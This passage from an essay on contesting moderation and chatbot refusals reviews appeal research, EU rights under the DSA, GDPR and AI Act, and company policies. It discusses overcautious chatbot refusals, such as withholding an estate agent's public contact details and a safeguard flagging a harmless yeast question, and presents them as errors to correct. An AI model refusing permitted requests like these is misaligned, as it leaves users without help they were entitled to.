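Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment on appeals against social media moderation. They compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and asked participants to rate how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision-making was and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs improved any of these ratings.

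This surprised the researchers, but the title, which is a quotation, suggests an explanation. People may not value an appeal if they don't believe that anyone with the power to change the outcome will read it. *Designing for Contestation* describes an earlier survey by Sarah Myers West in which 245 users had chosen not to appeal, and some of them said they didn't know how or didn't expect an answer. Activists, sex educators and others had the third step without the fourth when they used automated appeals to try to recover their posts or accounts, and Are's *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* describes the barriers they met.

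In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision, but many of their objections were to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the system. Someone who writes "I was quoting the insult to complain about it" is claiming an exception to the rule, while someone who writes "Adults can cope with insults" is disputing the reason for it. Both have had to think about the norm, which a person who simply loses a post doesn't have to do. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide for people who work in moderation, recommends that companies offer appeals partly because they show how much users know and understand about policies. Researchers could use appeals in the same way, by checking whether the writer has identified the right rule, its purpose and a relevant exception.

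Vaccaro and colleagues didn't score the appeals that way, and hardly anyone has. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, argue that the design of an appeal process matters because it affects how fair people think a decision is and how satisfied they are. Most researchers have measured perceived fairness and satisfaction. Vaccaro (2021), in *Contestability For Content Moderation*, describes workshops where people from communities that had had trouble with moderation proposed their own designs. They asked for representation, better communication and more compassion, none of which is the same as understanding the rule.

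| Design | What researchers measured | Did they test understanding of a norm? |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against moderation decisions | Fairness, accountability, trust, control | No |
| Explanations for removed Reddit posts | Fairness, later violations | Only by asking people whether they understood |
| Chatbot refusals with a reason | Satisfaction, helpfulness and similar ratings | No |
| Moral advice with a reason | Which verdict people chose | No |

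A design can do badly on fairness and still teach people a good deal. Someone who loses an appeal after a proper exchange of arguments may resent the result but understand much better what the rule is for. The failure of Vaccaro and colleagues' designs is therefore evidence against using appeals to make people happier with moderation, but it is very little evidence about whether appeals help people learn.

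### European rights to reasons and appeals

The European Union has turned several of the five steps into law for online platforms. Article 17 of its Digital Services Act (DSA), as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a service that stores users' content to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" to users whose posts it restricts. Article 20, headed *Internal complaint-handling system*, requires platforms to let users complain about removals, suspensions and similar decisions. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body, usually for free.

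People have used these rights to appeal 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms themselves, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, rather than to remove content that someone had reported as illegal. So these people, like chatbot users, are nearly always dealing with a company's rule.

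People mostly appeal when they think the platform got it wrong, so the 30% isn't an error rate for moderation as a whole. Reversal rates also vary widely between platforms. In a tally on a personal blog, Kieran Maynard's *DSA appeals*, the share of complaints that led to a reversal ranges from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN.

The outside bodies handle far fewer cases. One of the largest, Appeals Centre Europe, published its results for April 2025 to March 2026 in its *Transparency Report* (2026).

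| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Never received the content and decided for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 88% of these decisions including defaults, but only 59% of those in which somebody reviewed the content. Defaults teach users almost nothing about the rules, because nobody reviews the content. A user suspended for hate speech can win by default, after a wait that averages 65 days across all cases, and still not know whether the post was hate speech.

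A full review can identify an exception that software missed. In December 2025 a Czech photographer appealed after Facebook removed an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as the rules require. Evidently the photographer understood the rule and the software misapplied it. Appeals Centre Europe recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Facebook did so in March.

The outside bodies' decisions don't bind the platforms. Eder, Russo and colleagues give figures in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where two of them work. Platforms ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in about 65% of cases, but the rate was close to 90% at TikTok and around 13% at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Eder and colleagues argue that well-reasoned decisions could also help platforms find and fix badly applied policies,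 which is the fifth step. That is plausible, but they give no example of a platform changing a rule for this reason, and a dispute body has an interest in promoting the idea.

### Whether these rights cover chatbot refusals

Article 17 covers information "provided by the recipient of the service", meaning the user. Someone who asks for Dana's address hasn't posted anything the company could take down. The refusal withholds something the model might have written, so on a natural reading the company owes the user no statement of reasons. A lawyer might reply that the request itself is information from the user, and that a refusal suspends part of the service. That argument seems weak, because the user can immediately ask about something else.

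On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, as it announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's risks to, for example, fundamental rights, elections and the well-being of minors. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that these duties clearly cover the search function, which about 159 million people in the EU use, but that it is unsettled whether they cover ordinary chat. Chat might count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to include in its risk assessment.

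Even if it does, a duty to assess risks gives a refused user no right to an explanation. Approved researchers' new ability to request data from OpenAI to study such risks may be more useful. If regulators interpret the new rules broadly, researchers might be able to ask the company which topics its models refuse, instead of testing them from outside as Dai and colleagues did. Public evidence of a sudden rise in refusals about abortion could pressure the rule's authors in a way that one student's complaint can't.

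Two other European laws give people rights to contest decisions or have them explained. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone when they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, as the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) explains in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Where the law allows such decisions, people can generally contest them, ask for a human to intervene, and request meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems for decisions with similar effects.

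| Right | What it covers | The refusal to give Dana's address |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, reasons | Restrictions on what a user has posted | Apparently not covered |
| DSA, complaints and outside disputes | Platforms' decisions about content and accounts | Apparently not covered |
| GDPR | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Hardly ever covered |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions of similar weight that rely on certain high-risk systems | Hardly ever covered |

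The last two rights suit cases like the one Schmude and colleagues discussed with their experts, in which a French welfare agency's algorithm flags people for possible fraud. They would probably also cover an assistant's refusals if a benefits office let it turn down claims by itself. But *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that human oversight may fail to protect people, and could even make things worse, unless somebody keeps checking whether the reviewers are effective.

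### What AI companies offer

Because the law mostly doesn't regulate refusals, users depend on what companies choose to provide. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says that users can appeal enforcement actions, such as restrictions on access to someone's custom version of ChatGPT. The company "may" notify users and give reasons, and it reverses the action if the appeal succeeds. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* page says the company aims to complete most reviews within ten business days. OpenAI designed this process for actions it takes against a user's content or activity, which don't include a refusal such as "I can't help with that."

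OpenAI may also not reliably answer the messages it invites. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, says it reported harmful answers from ChatGPT and heard back about only one of them. Those complaints were that the model had been too permissive, so they don't show how OpenAI would handle complaints about refusals.

Companies do much better at publishing their rules. A user who is refused can look up OpenAI's Model Spec and see that estate agents' contact details aren't meant to be private. That gives the user a standard to hold the company to, and outsiders can criticise the rule without waiting to be refused. The October 2026 revision relies more on values and judgement, which probably gives users more room to argue in the conversation that a case is exceptional, but fewer definite rules to quote when the model gets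 it wrong.

Anthropic deliberately closes its hard constraints to argument within a conversation, because a rule that gives way to a clever enough argument wouldn't be predictable. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to stay firm even when an argument for crossing one of these lines seems compelling, though Claude may admit that the argument is interesting. As with Raz's receptionist, the discussion can happen at another time. Anthropic publishes the constraints and its reasons for them, so people can dispute them in public, where a bad argument does less damage than it might in a conversation about nerve agents.

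For ordinary refusals, the same document sets a default that Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere, but it doesn't require Claude to explain why.

Telling users that a safeguard has acted matters even more when it passes their request to a different model, as happened with some requests to Claude Fable 5, because they still get a normal-looking answer. A label reading "Opus 4.8 answered this question" would show that the model had changed but not which rule caused the change. A biologist who asked about baker's yeast can't object that her question was harmless unless she knows that a safeguard flagged it as dangerous.

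Some companies also relax certain restrictions for professionals who prove who they are, for instance in computer security. A chatbot can't check anyone's story, so users make their case to the company once, in an application, instead of arguing with each refusal. Verified users then have to make more of the judgements themselves, which should keep them in practice. Everyone else still sees the same refusals, and would learn that the norm has an exception only if the refusal mentioned it. A student or freelancer with good reasons may also have no employer to vouch for them.

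### Whether openness is worth the trouble

A company can explain the purpose of a rule while keeping secret what triggers its filter. This answers much of the usual argument for saying little, which is that explanations help people with bad intentions. Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that companies worry about users "gaming the system", and the Reddit users who changed a post just enough to get past the software are a fair example. Those users were helped by learning what had triggered the filter. Telling a stalker that addresses can help stalkers, by contrast, gives him nothing he can use. The argument is stronger for subjects like toxin design, where a detailed reason could point to the dangerous step. In those cases a company can keep the reason general in public and show the details to an outside auditor, as Alfrink and colleagues suggest for legitimate secrets.

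Workload is a more serious problem. An article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit warns that human review of automated decisions could be too much work. Suppose a chatbot refuses 100 million people once a month and 1% of them object. A reviewer who handles 50 objections a day for 20 days gets through 1,000, so the company would need 1,000 reviewers. That is a lot, but not absurd for a company with 100 million users. Platforms in the EU already receive around 7 million appeals a month, averaging the Commission's total over two years, though software presumably handles many of them.

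Speed may be harder to fix. Somebody with a court deadline next week can't wait 65 days, and most people who want a chatbot's help will have found another way within the hour. For them an appeal is less useful than a refusal that suggests asking the court. Companies could save human review for the fifth step, by grouping similar objections and reviewing a sample of each group. A reviewer who reads 50 complaints about refused lists of estate agents has probably seen enough to correct the rule for everyone. This would also ease the burden on individuals, who now have to fight each case alone.

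Lastly, few people read the reasons behind a rule. The doctors in McDonald's second trial borrowed none of the articles behind their reminders, and chatbot users seem unlikely to study a long policy document. They are much more likely to read a sentence inside the refusal. Still, a few readers are enough to get a rule corrected. One determined estate agent who finds the relevant line in a published policy can get a silly refusal fixed for millions of people, although the fix won't teach them anything about privacy.
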